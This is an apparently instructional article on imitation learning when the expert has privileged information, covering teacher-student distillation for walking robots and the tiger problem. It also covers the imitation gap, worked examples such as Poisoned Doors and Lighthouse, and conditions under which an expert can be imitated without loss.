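# Imitating an expert who sees more than the learner: the imitation gap and its remedies

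## What the expert sees and what the learner sees

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy an expert. The expert may be another program or a person whose actions engineers have recorded. Often the expert has information that the machine won't have when it is in use. Engineers usually arrange this on purpose, most clearly with walking robots, because a well-informed expert is easier to produce.

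Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, trained a humanoid robot to cross slopes, stairs and stepping stones. They first trained four control programs in a simulator, without cameras, one each for slopes, climbing stairs, descending stairs and stepping stones. Each program received a height map, a grid of 1.6 by 1.0 metres with the height of the ground at every 10 centimetres. A simulator can supply this map exactly because it generates the terrain, but a real robot has no such map. The team then trained one new program that received only images from depth cameras, which measure distance at each pixel, and noisy readings from the robot's own body. They adjusted it until its joint commands came close to those of the four map-reading programs. With this program the physical robot, whose foot is 21 centimetres long, walked up 20-degree slopes and across stones 25 centimetres square, set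 60 centimetres apart.

The program that copies the expert is the learner, which many papers call the student or trainee. An expert that is itself a program, such as each of the four map-reading programs, is a teacher, and the training code can query it for its action in any situation. A human expert, or demonstrator, leaves only a record of what he or she did.

The height map is privileged information, meaning information that the expert or the training algorithm has during training but the learner does not have in use. Privileged information can be partial. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, allow any amount of it, from one extra sensor reading to the full truth about the situation. It can also be inaccurate. Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, trained a robot dog to walk along narrow beams under an unknown load, and deliberately added errors of up to 10 centimetres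 to the teacher's height map. A teacher can also be better than the learner without having more information, as when a small language model copies a large one and both read the same text. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls teaching "information-symmetric" when both get the same input and "information-asymmetric" when the teacher gets more, which is the only case that matters here.

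### States, observations and beliefs

The standard vocabulary for acting on incomplete information comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to artificial intelligence.

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For a walking robot, that includes its position and speed, the shape of the ground and how slippery it is. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. The history is all the observations and actions so far in an episode, which is one attempt at the task. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. The learner's policy has to work from the history, while a teacher's policy may work from the state itself. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest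 expected total reward. The states, actions, observations and rewards, together with the probabilities that govern how actions change the state and how states produce observations, make up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. If every observation revealed the state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

*Keeping Jerk in Check* (Affonso, Angarola and colleagues, 2026) sets up legged walking this way. The learner gets recent depth images and body readings. The teacher also gets the true height map, the environment's physical parameters and a label for the terrain type.

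An agent that cannot observe the state can still use its history to assign a probability to each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. Kaelbling and her co-authors imagine a robot in an office building that is nearly certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If the robot simply acted on its best guess, it would ignore its uncertainty, when it might do better to look for a landmark or read a sign. They also point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything useful in the history, so no further detail about the past would help the agent earn more reward.

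An agent takes an information-gathering action, such as looking for a landmark, for what it reveals. The POMDP framework has no separate category for such actions, because any action can both change the world and reveal something about it. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and a robot that walks into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### The tiger problem

The same paper contains an example that has become standard. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent may also listen, for a reward of −1. It then hears the growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time.

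Opening a door without listening earns the average of +10 and −100, which is −45. Listening changes the belief by Bayes' rule. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, and the agent hears it on the left, then

new b = 0.85 b / (0.85 b + 0.15 (1 − b)).

One growl on the left therefore moves b from 0.5 to 0.85. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is now 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is negative because the penalty for the wrong door is ten times the reward for the correct one. A second growl on the left raises b to 0.7225 / 0.745, about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned b to 0.5. The value of b depends only on the lead, meaning how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

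| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Value of opening the other door | Average number of listens to reach this lead | Average total for always opening at this lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

The value of −45 is from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its probabilities and payoffs. In a game that ends when a door opens, the best policy waits for a lead of three growls and earns about 5.2. Waiting for a lead of four adds half a point to the value of opening the door but takes one and a half more listens on average.

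Kaelbling and colleagues mostly study a repeating version, in which opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again and later rewards count for less. The best rule there is to open at a lead of two, because further listening delays the next prize. If the opening counts as a move, this rule earns about 1.08 per move, against 0.98 for a lead of three. When a growl is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five.

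Suppose a teacher can see through the doors. It opens the prize door at once, without listening, and earns 10 every time. No policy that depends on listening can match this. In the one-round game, the best of them earns about 5.2, which is about 4.8 less. This difference between the expert's reward and the best reward possible with the learner's own observations is the unavoidable shortfall, which no training method can recover. Any further loss comes from how the learner was trained.

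### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, divides the training of such agents by the feedback they get, which is either a demonstration of the task or a score for how well they did it.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. Engineers record pairs of observations and expert actions, then train the policy by supervised learning to give the recorded actions a high probability. For a robot whose actions are joint positions, they usually minimise the squared difference between the policy's commands and the expert's. The method needs no reward and no trial and error, but its data cover only situations that the expert got into. The humanoid and the robot dog above therefore learned by a variant, DAgger, in which the learner acts and the teacher labels each situation the learner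 reaches with the action the teacher would take. With either method, a learner that copies a better-informed expert ends up with something like an average of the expert's actions over whatever it cannot observe.

A reinforcement learner has no expert to copy. It acts and receives rewards from the environment, and the algorithm makes an action more probable when the results were better than expected. In many algorithms, the expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and which engineers discard after training. Ren and colleagues trained the teacher for their robot dog this way, rewarding it for keeping to the commanded speed and for an even gait, and penalizing it for tilting, for slipping feet and, most heavily, for falling. But the algorithm can reinforce good behaviour only after the learner has come across it. In the tiger problem, listening never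 brings an immediate reward. It helps only later, when the agent opens a door, and only if the policy uses what the agent heard.

### Two places for the extra information

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, sort the practical uses of privileged information into two main types. In expert distillation, or teacher-student learning, an expert policy uses the privileged information, and a learner without it copies the expert. In the asymmetric actor-critic method, the learner's policy (the actor) uses only its own observations from the start and learns from reward, while the critic, the network that estimates how well the policy is doing, has access to the true state.

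In the tiger problem, a learner trained by expert distillation watches a teacher that sees the tiger and walks straight to the other door. With a privileged critic, the learner listens and opens doors itself, while a critic that sees the tiger estimates the future reward. In both cases, training may use the hidden state in any way, but Cai and his co-authors judge the finished policy only against others that rely on the history.

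Working systems often mix the two. The robot dog's teacher learned with a critic that received, among other things, the dog's exact mass distribution and the forces on its feet, and a learner that used a camera then copied that teacher. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for robots with colour-and-depth cameras, keeps a privileged critic and also runs two versions of the policy side by side, one on the true state and one on camera images. The amount of disagreement between them determines which one collects the next batch of experience. Another use, which fits neither type well, is to make the learner predict the hidden quantity. Ren's group trained a small network to estimate the change in the dog's mass and balance from recent body readings, using the simulator's true values as training targets. Lambrechts and his co-authors train a model of the environment to predict the privileged information instead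 of the raw observation.

### Why engineers separate acting from seeing

A policy that works from camera images must learn both to interpret the images and to choose actions. Learning both at once with reinforcement learning is slow and sometimes fails. According to *To Distill or Decide* (2025), distillation is attractive for robots with cameras because it avoids reinforcement learning on large, complicated observations. The paper also reports that some earlier teams who tried to do without privileged information could not get their robots to walk.

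When a teacher is trained first, it does the hard trial and error on a short list of exact numbers, and images come in only once the learner has a right answer to copy at every step. *VAIC* (2026), which trains humanoids to handle objects, switches the simulated camera off during the first stage and fills its input with zeros, so that the teacher learns only the physics of contact. The second-stage learner starts from the teacher's network, with the camera on.

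Computing limits are another reason to train the expert without camera images. Reinforcement learning for robots runs thousands of simulated copies at once, and rendering a camera image for each copy at every step takes a great deal of graphics memory. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a teacher that steers by simulated laser scans and a learner that steers by depth images. Zhang and colleagues found that existing simulators took between 9 and 147 seconds per training iteration with 1,024 simulated humanoids and four cameras each. Their own renderer cut this to 1.9 seconds, but they still ran only 1,024 robots on each graphics processor when training the learner, compared with 4,096 when training the teachers.

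### From 2009 to current practice

The term "privileged information" comes from Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist, who in 2009 described learning with a signal that is available in training but not afterwards. They studied classification, where the answer to one example does not affect what the next example will be. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of recent language-model training, traces the idea from there to distillation. Later theorists treated distillation as a special case of learning with privileged information, in which the teacher in effect passes that information to its student.

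In the following decade, researchers extended the idea to machines that act. Pinto and colleagues introduced the asymmetric actor-critic method in 2017, and by 2018 Choudhury and colleagues were imitating policies that had access to the full state. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, first trains a walking policy that receives the true physical conditions, then trains a second network to infer a summary of those conditions from the robot's recent movements. Driving researchers adopted the same arrangement, with an expert that gets the exact positions of other road users from a simulator and a learner that gets camera images.

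Training a learner to imitate an expert that sees more is now routine for legged robots that have to see the ground. Ren's group calls the imitation step common practice, and in *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) call privileged learning a standard recipe for legged locomotion. Sun's group trained a humanoid's learner, which has one depth camera on the chest, both to imitate a teacher with a clean height map and to earn the task reward. The humanoid walked a 1.5-kilometre outdoor route over stairs, slopes and grass without a reset.

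Language-model developers have adopted the idea more recently, using text as the privileged information. The text may be a reference solution to a mathematics problem, or notes on the mistakes the model made in its last attempt. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher and the student are the same network with the same parameters, and only the teacher's input includes the extra text, so no separate teacher has to be built. In one popular method, the model writes an answer without the extra text. The method then calculates how probable each token and its alternatives would have been with the extra text, and training moves the model's unaided probabilities towards those values.

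## Why imitation loses the actions that gather information

An expert with extra information skips the steps that the learner would need to take to get that information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that copies people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has only a camera. When it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it to see the other side. Nobody in the recordings does this, so the robot picks whatever looks ripe from the front.

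Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that such a learner ends up averaging the expert's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the learner. If the expert takes an action in none of those states, the average is zero and the learner never takes it either.

### The averaging result

Let s be the true state and o everything the learner has to go on, which may be its whole history. The expert takes action a with probability p(a | s) and the learner takes it with probability q(a | o). Each state makes up a share w(s) of the training data. Imitation training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action:

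loss = − Σ_s w(s) Σ_a p(a | s) log q(a | o)

An example adds 0 to the loss if the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and 0.69 if the learner gives it a probability of 0.5.

Several states can produce the same o. Group the sum by o, and let w(s | o) be the share of the cases with observation o in which the state is s. The learner has a single set of probabilities for the whole group, so log q(a | o) is a common factor and the expert's probabilities add up separately:

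loss = − Σ_o w(o) Σ_a m(a | o) log q(a | o), where m(a | o) = Σ_s w(s | o) p(a | s)

Here m(a | o) is the expert's average probability of taking action a when the learner observes o. The expert's behaviour affects the loss only through this average. The last step uses Gibbs' inequality. Since log x ≤ x − 1, we have Σ m log(q/m) ≤ Σ (q − m) ≤ 0, so −Σ m log q, and therefore the learner's loss, is smallest when q = m.

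Suppose three states look alike to the learner and make up 30%, 10% and 60% of the cases. If the expert turns left in the first two and right in the third, the learner turns left 40% of the time and right 60%, whichever state it is in.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, reached the same result by minimising the KL divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that the learner cannot affect. They call the average the expert's implicit policy. They also make clear that the weights w(s | o) depend on whose actions produced the training situations, which matters in the Lighthouse example below.

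When actions are continuous and training minimises squared error, the learner outputs the expert's mean action, which can be one the expert would never take. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left or on the right, depending on a map that the learner lacks. If the two cases are equally common, the learner averages the two steering commands and drives straight at the obstacle.

### Why more data or a larger network does not help

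The proof already assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any policy available to the learner, and an exactly minimized loss. More data or a larger network would only make the learner match the average more closely.

Cai and colleagues prove that a policy distilled from a better-informed expert can be strictly worse than the best policy based on the history, even with unlimited data and a perfectly solved training objective. This holds even in observable POMDPs, a class of problems whose observations are informative enough that algorithms without privileged information have guarantees.

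Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, add that the imitation loss has a minimum above zero whenever the teacher acts differently in states that look alike to the learner. With two equally likely states and two different actions, the minimum is log 2, or about 0.69. An engineer who sees the loss level off there could easily conclude that the network is too small.

They also tested the explanation on trained networks, using a task called TunnelVision. An agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid with randomly placed obstacles, and hitting one ends the attempt. The teacher sees all the cells around the agent, but the learner sees only the three in front of it. The learner therefore has to turn to see what lies to the side, which the teacher has no reason to do. The teacher always reached the goal. Learners with the limited view reached it 12% of the time when trained by behaviour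 cloning, 15% when trained by DAgger, and always when trained by reinforcement learning.

The group then repeated the training on all its tasks but gave the learners the same information as the teacher. Every imitation method now matched the teacher or came close. Since the methods had not changed, the missing information had caused most of the failure.

### Imitation in the tiger problem

In the tiger problem from the previous section, the expert sees which door the tiger is behind and opens the other one without listening. At the start the learner has heard nothing, so it can't tell the two possible states apart. The imitator therefore copies the expert's average behavior across both states, opening each door half the time and never listening, and earns −45 on average.

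The expert's recordings don't show that its choice is informed. As Vuorio and colleagues point out, a naive imitator treats the expert as if it were picking doors at random. In their version of the problem, listening once always reveals where the tiger is, so the best policy listens once and earns 9 if later rewards aren't discounted. The imitator never listens, so it still earns −45 on average.

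Making the learner listen once before it starts copying still leaves it with a negative expected reward. Suppose it hears a growl on the left, so that the probability of a tiger there is 85%. The expert, who can see the tiger, still opens a door immediately, choosing the right-hand one in 85% of such cases and the left-hand one in the other 15%. The learner copies these proportions, so it gets the prize with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Its expected reward for opening a door is 0.745 × 10 − 0.255 × 100 = −18.05, and the penalty for listening brings the total to about −19.

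Always opening the likelier door would lose less, but opening a door is worthwhile only after more listening. The expert never advises listening, however unsure the learner is.

If the learner listens a fixed number of times before copying the expert, its expected total rises from −19 with one listen to −10.8 with two, and peaks at about +0.7 with seven. The best policy for the one-round game earns 5.2 with an average of about four listens, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and continues when the growls conflict. The learner cannot learn when to stop from the expert's advice, because the expert would open a door at every point.

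### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and his co-authors designed a problem, Poisoned Doors, in which the agent can't listen for clues. It faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind a combination lock whose code is the same in every episode. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, has a reward of 2, and the other two have a reward of −2.

The expert knows which of the three doors has the prize, so it opens that door and earns 2. An agent without this knowledge does best by learning the code for the locked first door, which earns 1 every time. But the expert never touches that door, so the imitator picks evenly among the other three and earns (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 on average, about −0.67. Even entering a wrong code at the first door would be better, since that pays 0. With N doors, the imitator earns −2(N − 3)/(N − 1) on average, which approaches −2 as N grows.

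Imitation can also lose the safe option when that option makes sense only for an agent that doesn't know what the expert knows. Warrington's group gives a similar example, in which an agent should walk around a frozen lake if it cannot see where the ice is weak.

Even when the expert does show the learner's best action, the learner may take it too rarely. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a game with two doors, each equally likely to be the correct one. The reward is 2 for opening the left door when it is correct, 1 for opening the right door when it is correct, and 0 for opening the wrong door. The expert sees which door is correct, so it opens each door half the time. The imitator can't see this, so it copies those frequencies and averages a reward of 0.75. An agent that always opened the left door would average 1. The imitator can't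 learn to do this because its training data contain the expert's choices but not the rewards.

Imitation often gives the learner a useful start before it goes on to learn from reward, but Weihs's team argues that in Poisoned Doors it is strictly worse than no imitation at all. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an action that the learner sometimes tries. An untrained policy that picks evenly among the four doors tries the locked one in a quarter of its episodes. A policy trained by imitation almost never tries it, so it must first unlearn its preference for the other three doors and then find the code. In the experiments the code had ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which makes 59,049 possible codes. A wrong code earns no reward however many digits are correct, so the learner cannot build on partial success.

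In those experiments, from 2020, reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the reward for choosing the locked door without the code. Imitation alone earned −0.59, and the usual combinations of the two at the time earned −0.17. Each figure is an estimate for the best of ten randomly chosen training settings, which may be why imitation did slightly better than −0.67. Only ADVISOR, the team's own method, earned 1. It changes the weight on imitation from one situation to the next.

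A learner can easily pick up a long code by copying it, but would almost never find it by chance. An expert who did not know where the prize was would enter the code every time, and a learner that copied this expert would earn 1.

### The Lighthouse

In the same paper, the one-dimensional Lighthouse problem shows how an imitator can fail to learn to search. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, N steps from each end, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent can see i steps in each direction and remembers its own moves. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it.

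The best learner picks a direction and walks until the end of the corridor comes into view, after N − i steps. If the goal is there, the learner walks on to it. If not, the learner turns round and walks to the other end. On average this takes 2N − i steps.

The imitator has no such plan. Until an end comes into view, the expert's advice is to go left in half the cases and right in the other half, so the imitator chooses a direction at random at every step. An appendix to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves this, and also that the imitator acts like the expert once it has seen an end of the corridor. A random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get N − i steps from its starting point, while the plan takes N − i. The imitator's average total is therefore (N − i)² + N. With N = 10 and a view of one step, the expert needs 10 steps, the best learner averages 19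 and the imitator averages 91.

Unlike the imitator in the tiger problem, this one takes the actions that would reveal the goal, because walking is also how it searches. But it doesn't keep walking in one direction long enough to find the goal.

The coin-tossing depends on where the training situations come from. The proof treats all states as equally common, so a history of three steps to the right occurs as often when the goal is on the left as when it is on the right. In recordings of the expert's own walks, however, a step to the right happens only when the goal is on the right, and the next step is always to the right. A learner that remembers its last move and trains on these recordings chooses a direction at random once and then keeps to it. This is the correct way to begin the search, but if the learner reaches the wrong end, it is in a situation that never occurs in the recordings,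 and it has not learned to turn back.

Trained networks show signs of both patterns. In another of Mammadov's tasks, Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to reach a target corner that only the teacher knows. The learner trained on the teacher's recordings succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as one that picked a corner at random and went there. DAgger raised this to only 38%. In the situations the learner itself reaches, the teacher's advice again points towards different corners in different episodes. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time, which an agent can do by visiting the corners in turn.

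In 2020, Weihs and his co-authors ran a two-dimensional Lighthouse experiment in which they varied how far the teacher could see. A learner that copied a teacher with the same field of view came close to the best possible result. Copying a teacher that could see only slightly further made the learner's searches much longer, though the teachers with the longest view were not always the worst to copy.

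### The unavoidable shortfall and the imitation gap

The difference in reward between the expert and the imitator is the unavoidable shortfall plus the imitation gap. The imitation gap is the difference in reward between the best policy possible with the learner's observations and the imitator, and a better training method could close it. The table gives both for each example.

| Problem | Expert | Best learner | Imitator | Unavoidable shortfall | Imitation gap |
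|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, one round, 85% reliable hearing | 10 | 5.2 | −45 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| Tiger, perfect hearing (Vuorio and colleagues) | 10 | 9 | −45 | 1 | 54 |
| Two doors paying 2 and 1 (Li and colleagues) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Poisoned Doors, four doors | 2 | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Lighthouse, N = 10, view of one step (average steps) | 10 | 19 | 91 | 9 | 72 |

The payoffs and rules come from the papers, and some of the totals are calculated from those payoffs and rules. The perfect-hearing row does not discount later rewards.

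The unavoidable shortfall can shrink while the imitation gap grows. In the tiger problem, perfect hearing reduces the shortfall from 4.8 to 1 but widens the imitation gap, because the learner's best policy improves and the imitator does not. In the game with doors that give rewards of 2 and 1, two thirds of the difference between the expert and the imitator is unavoidable, so even a perfect remedy would recover only the remaining 0.25.

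The imitation loss is a poor guide to the size of either part. In both tiger problems and the two-door game, the expert chooses each of two doors equally often, so the loss levels off at 0.69 in all three. But the imitation gap is 50.2 in the first tiger problem, 54 in the second and 0.25 in the two-door game.

Papers use the term "imitation gap" differently. Weihs's team, in the paper that made it popular, uses it for any difference between the learned policy and the expert's. By that definition, there can be a gap without any loss of performance. For example, if two routes are equally good and the expert chooses between them using something the learner cannot see, the learner will mix the two and get the same reward. Vuorio's group uses the term for the difference between what the expert and the learner can observe. Mammadov and colleagues use it for lost performance, but they subtract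 the learner's result from the teacher's, so their gap includes the unavoidable shortfall.

Their measure needs only two numbers that are easy to get, whereas the learner's best policy is usually unknown outside small examples. A learner trained by reinforcement learning on its own observations can stand in for that policy, but its performance is only a lower bound. In Mammadov's Corners and TunnelVision, this reference learner always succeeded, as the teacher did, so the whole difference in success rate is imitation gap. In a third task, collecting objects in a three-dimensional room, the reference learner succeeded 78% of the time, DAgger 84%, and the group's own method 98%. Compared with the reference learner alone, DAgger would seem to have no imitation gap, but the 98% result shows that its gap was at least 14 percentage points.

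## When an expert who sees more can be imitated without loss

A learner can imitate an expert without loss if the extra information never changes what the expert does, or if the learner can work out that information for itself. For example, a teacher for a robot arm may know the exact weight of every cup, but if it grips light and heavy cups the same way, a learner that cannot weigh them can copy it perfectly. A learner with two successive photographs of a ball can calculate the speed that a simulator would give the teacher directly.

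Warrington and colleagues give an exact condition on how the expert and the learner act. Cai and colleagues give one on the environment, under which the learner's history always reveals the state.

### Zero divergence on the learner's own path

Let s be the state, h the learner's history, p(· | s) the expert's action probabilities and q(· | h) the learner's. Warrington's team calls the two policies an identifiable pair if

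average of KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | h) ) = 0

where the average runs over the states and histories that occur when the learner acts. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the learner matches the expert's probabilities in every situation it reaches. Situations it never reaches don't count. Since the two policies start from the same place and act alike at every step, they also earn the same reward. The condition therefore rules out an unavoidable shortfall as well as an imitation gap.

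A task may have several equally good experts. Warrington's team calls the task itself identifiable if every optimal expert forms an identifiable pair with its perfect imitator, the policy that averages the expert's actions. The team proves that, for such a task, repeated rounds of DAgger bring the learner towards the best policy possible with its own observations. The proof assumes that the expert is optimal, that the learner's network can represent the policy it needs, and that each round finds the exact minimum. Real training finds the minimum only approximately.

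The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example of two equally good routes, the divergence is above zero but the learner loses no reward. Imitation can be harmless even when the expert earns far more than any learner could. If the agent in the tiger problem had no option to listen, every policy without access to the tiger's location would earn −45 on average, including the imitator's, so the imitation gap would be zero. The divergence would still be 0.69 and the unavoidable shortfall 55.

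Warrington and his co-authors call identifiability a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice. In 2021 they tested two small grid tasks without identifiability. The reward was −2 for each step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In the first task, the frozen lake from the previous section, the expert scored 10.66 and the best learner would score 4, but the imitator walked straight across and averaged −26.6. In the second, the agent could take a detour to press a button that revealed the hazard. The expert never needed the button and scored 6. The best learner would press it and score 2, but the imitator ignored it and averaged −54.

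### Why a small divergence guarantees little

Warrington's team points out that a learner that almost matches its expert can still earn much less reward, and that the reward can be arbitrarily low at any divergence above zero.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a road and must either cross, which earns 1, or turn back, which earns 0. In one case out of 100 a car is coming, and only the expert can see it. The expert turns back in those cases and crosses in the others, so it averages 0.99. The imitator can't tell the cases apart and turns back at random 1% of the time. Its average divergence from the expert is

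0.99 × log(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 0.056

The divergence here is 0.056, less than a tenth of the 0.69 in the tiger problem. If the penalty for a collision is 10, the imitator averages 0.88, and the best learner, which always crosses, averages 0.89. If the penalty is 1,000, the best learner always turns back and gets 0, but the imitator averages −8.9. The divergence is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the penalty.

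Averaging over a long trip hides the problem further. If the robot also makes 999 routine decisions that it copies perfectly, the average divergence per decision falls to about 0.00006, but the robot has just as many collisions.

A limit on the stakes restores some guarantee. For a single decision whose best and worst rewards differ by R, Pinsker's inequality implies that the learner earns at most R × √(KL/2) less than the expert. With a collision cost of 1,000, this bound is about 167, though the actual loss is 9.9. In a long task the bound is usually too loose to be useful, because one wrong action can spoil everything that follows.

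### When the history fixes the state

A filter, in engineering, is a procedure that updates a belief with each new observation. Cai's team says that a POMDP satisfies the deterministic filter condition if this belief always gives probability 1 to a single state. In symbols, there must be a function ψ such that

s_t = ψ( s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t )

for every previous state, action and new observation that can occur together. The first observation must also fix the first state.

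For example, a car park might be empty when it opens each morning and have a camera at its only gate that photographs each car as it enters or leaves. The state is the number of cars inside. No single photograph shows this number, but the previous count and the newest photograph give the new count. The function ψ that computes the new count from these two must exist, but nobody has to know it in advance.

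Cai and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the full history always determines the current state. If the condition holds, applying ψ repeatedly from the first observation on gives the current state. Conversely, suppose that some state, action and observation could lead to two different new states. Any history that reached that state and continued with that action and observation would leave both new states possible, so it would not determine the current state.

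Several classes of problem that theorists had already studied are special cases:

| Class | What must hold | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Block MDP | Two different states never produce the same observation | Photographs of a noughts-and-crosses board, which vary in angle and light but each show one position |
| k-step decodable POMDP | The last k observations, with the actions between them, fix the state | A ball in flight, where one photograph shows its position and two also show its speed (k = 2) |
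| Deterministic POMDP | The start is known and every action has exactly one result, so observations may be useless | Walking through one's own flat in the dark by counting steps |

The car park fits none of these neatly, because cars come and go at random and working out the count may require the whole day's photographs. Cai's team covers this case with a further class, in which the number of observations needed is unknown and may be as large as the episode's length.

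If the condition holds, a learner with perfect memory can compute the state and copy any expert exactly, so every expert forms an identifiable pair with its imitator. A pair can also be identifiable when the condition fails. For example, the teacher that grips all cups alike is identifiable even though the learner's history never reveals the weight.

The condition is demanding because it applies at every step, including the first. In the tiger problem with perfect hearing, listening once reveals where the tiger is, but the condition still fails because the learner doesn't know this before it listens. The condition requires that the learner never has anything left to find out, so it excludes every task in which the learner must look, search or ask, including the Lighthouse and the Corners task. Strictly speaking, a walking robot fails it too, since it can't know how slippery the ground is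 before its first step. The choice between imitation and learning from reward depends partly on how much approximate decodability or motor noise the learner can tolerate.

The learner also needs enough memory to use its history. If it receives only the latest photograph of the ball, it cannot tell how fast the ball is moving, even though the problem satisfies the condition.

### The guarantee for distillation

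Cai and colleagues analyse a version of distillation that separates identifying the state from choosing the action. Their algorithm first finds a good expert for the fully visible problem, then runs it in the simulator and records each previous state, action, new observation and new state in a lookup table. In use, the learner starts from its first observation, looks up the state at each step and takes the action the expert would take there.

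Since only one new state can follow a given combination, the algorithm needs to see each combination just once, and the learner makes a mistake only when it meets a combination that is not in the table. The team bounds the reward lost to such mistakes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the table fails somewhere in 1% of the expert's episodes, then over 20 steps the learner loses at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 in total reward.

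The resulting theorem guarantees, with any chosen level of confidence, that the learner comes as close to the expert as desired. The number of episodes and the computing time required grow polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps and with the precision required.

Without privileged information, the number of episodes needed for a k-step decodable problem grows exponentially with k. For example, with 10 possible observations, 4 actions and k = 5, there are 25.6 million possible sequences of recent experience. With privileged information, the simulator supplies the previous state, so the algorithm has to learn only one step at a time. If the problem has 50 states, its lookup table has at most 2,000 entries.

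A table doesn't work for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly. Cai's team replaces it with a classifier and proves a similar result, in which the number of episodes needed depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers instead of the number of possible images. The family must contain a classifier that always identifies the state correctly.

The team also tested the method on eight small, randomly generated problems that satisfy the condition. Distillation had the highest average reward in all eight, ahead of three methods with a privileged critic, though usually by less than the reported spread. In one block MDP, for example, it earned 6.67 and the next best method earned 6.36, with spreads of about 0.5.

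### Informative observations are not enough

A history that nearly determines the state may not be enough for distillation to nearly succeed. Distillation can fall short even in observable POMDPs, as the previous section noted. Cai and colleagues define these by a number γ, above 0 and at most 1, that measures how informative the observations are. For any two beliefs about the state, the resulting observation probabilities must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. At γ = 1, every observation reveals the state.

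Their counterexample has two states and a single decision, which can be pictured as choosing a repair for a faulty machine with a warning lamp. In state 1 the lamp is always off, and in state 2 it lights with probability γ. Repair A earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Repair B earns a smaller amount ε in state 2 and nothing in state 1. State 1 has probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), so the two states are equally likely whenever the lamp is off.

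Take γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. State 1 then has probability 1/3 and state 2 has probability 2/3. The lamp lights in 1/3 of all cases, always in state 2, and then everyone chooses repair B and earns 0.2. In the other 2/3 of cases the lamp is off. The expert knows the state and chooses A in half of these cases and B in the other half. The imitator copies the proportions and earns

0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

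A learner that always chose A when the lamp was off would earn 0.5 in those cases. Over all cases the expert averages 0.467, the best learner 0.4 and the imitator 0.267.

The team shows that, in general, the imitation gap in this problem is at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4. For the values above, this bound is 0.8 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.1, and the exact gap is 0.133. With a more informative lamp, γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.02, and it reaches zero only when γ = 1 or ε = 1. At γ = 1 the lamp reveals the state. At ε = 1 the two repairs are equally valuable, so with the lamp off it doesn't matter which one the learner chooses.

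Collecting the data with a different policy would not help, because there is only one decision and the state is set before it. Switching among the usual f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, would not help either. With the lamp off, each of them is smallest when the learner chooses A and B equally often.

### Testing an expert before imitating it

These conditions are hard to check directly on a real task. A simulated humanoid has too many states to list, and identifiability refers to a learner that doesn't exist yet. But an engineer can train a network to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations alone and measure its error on new examples.

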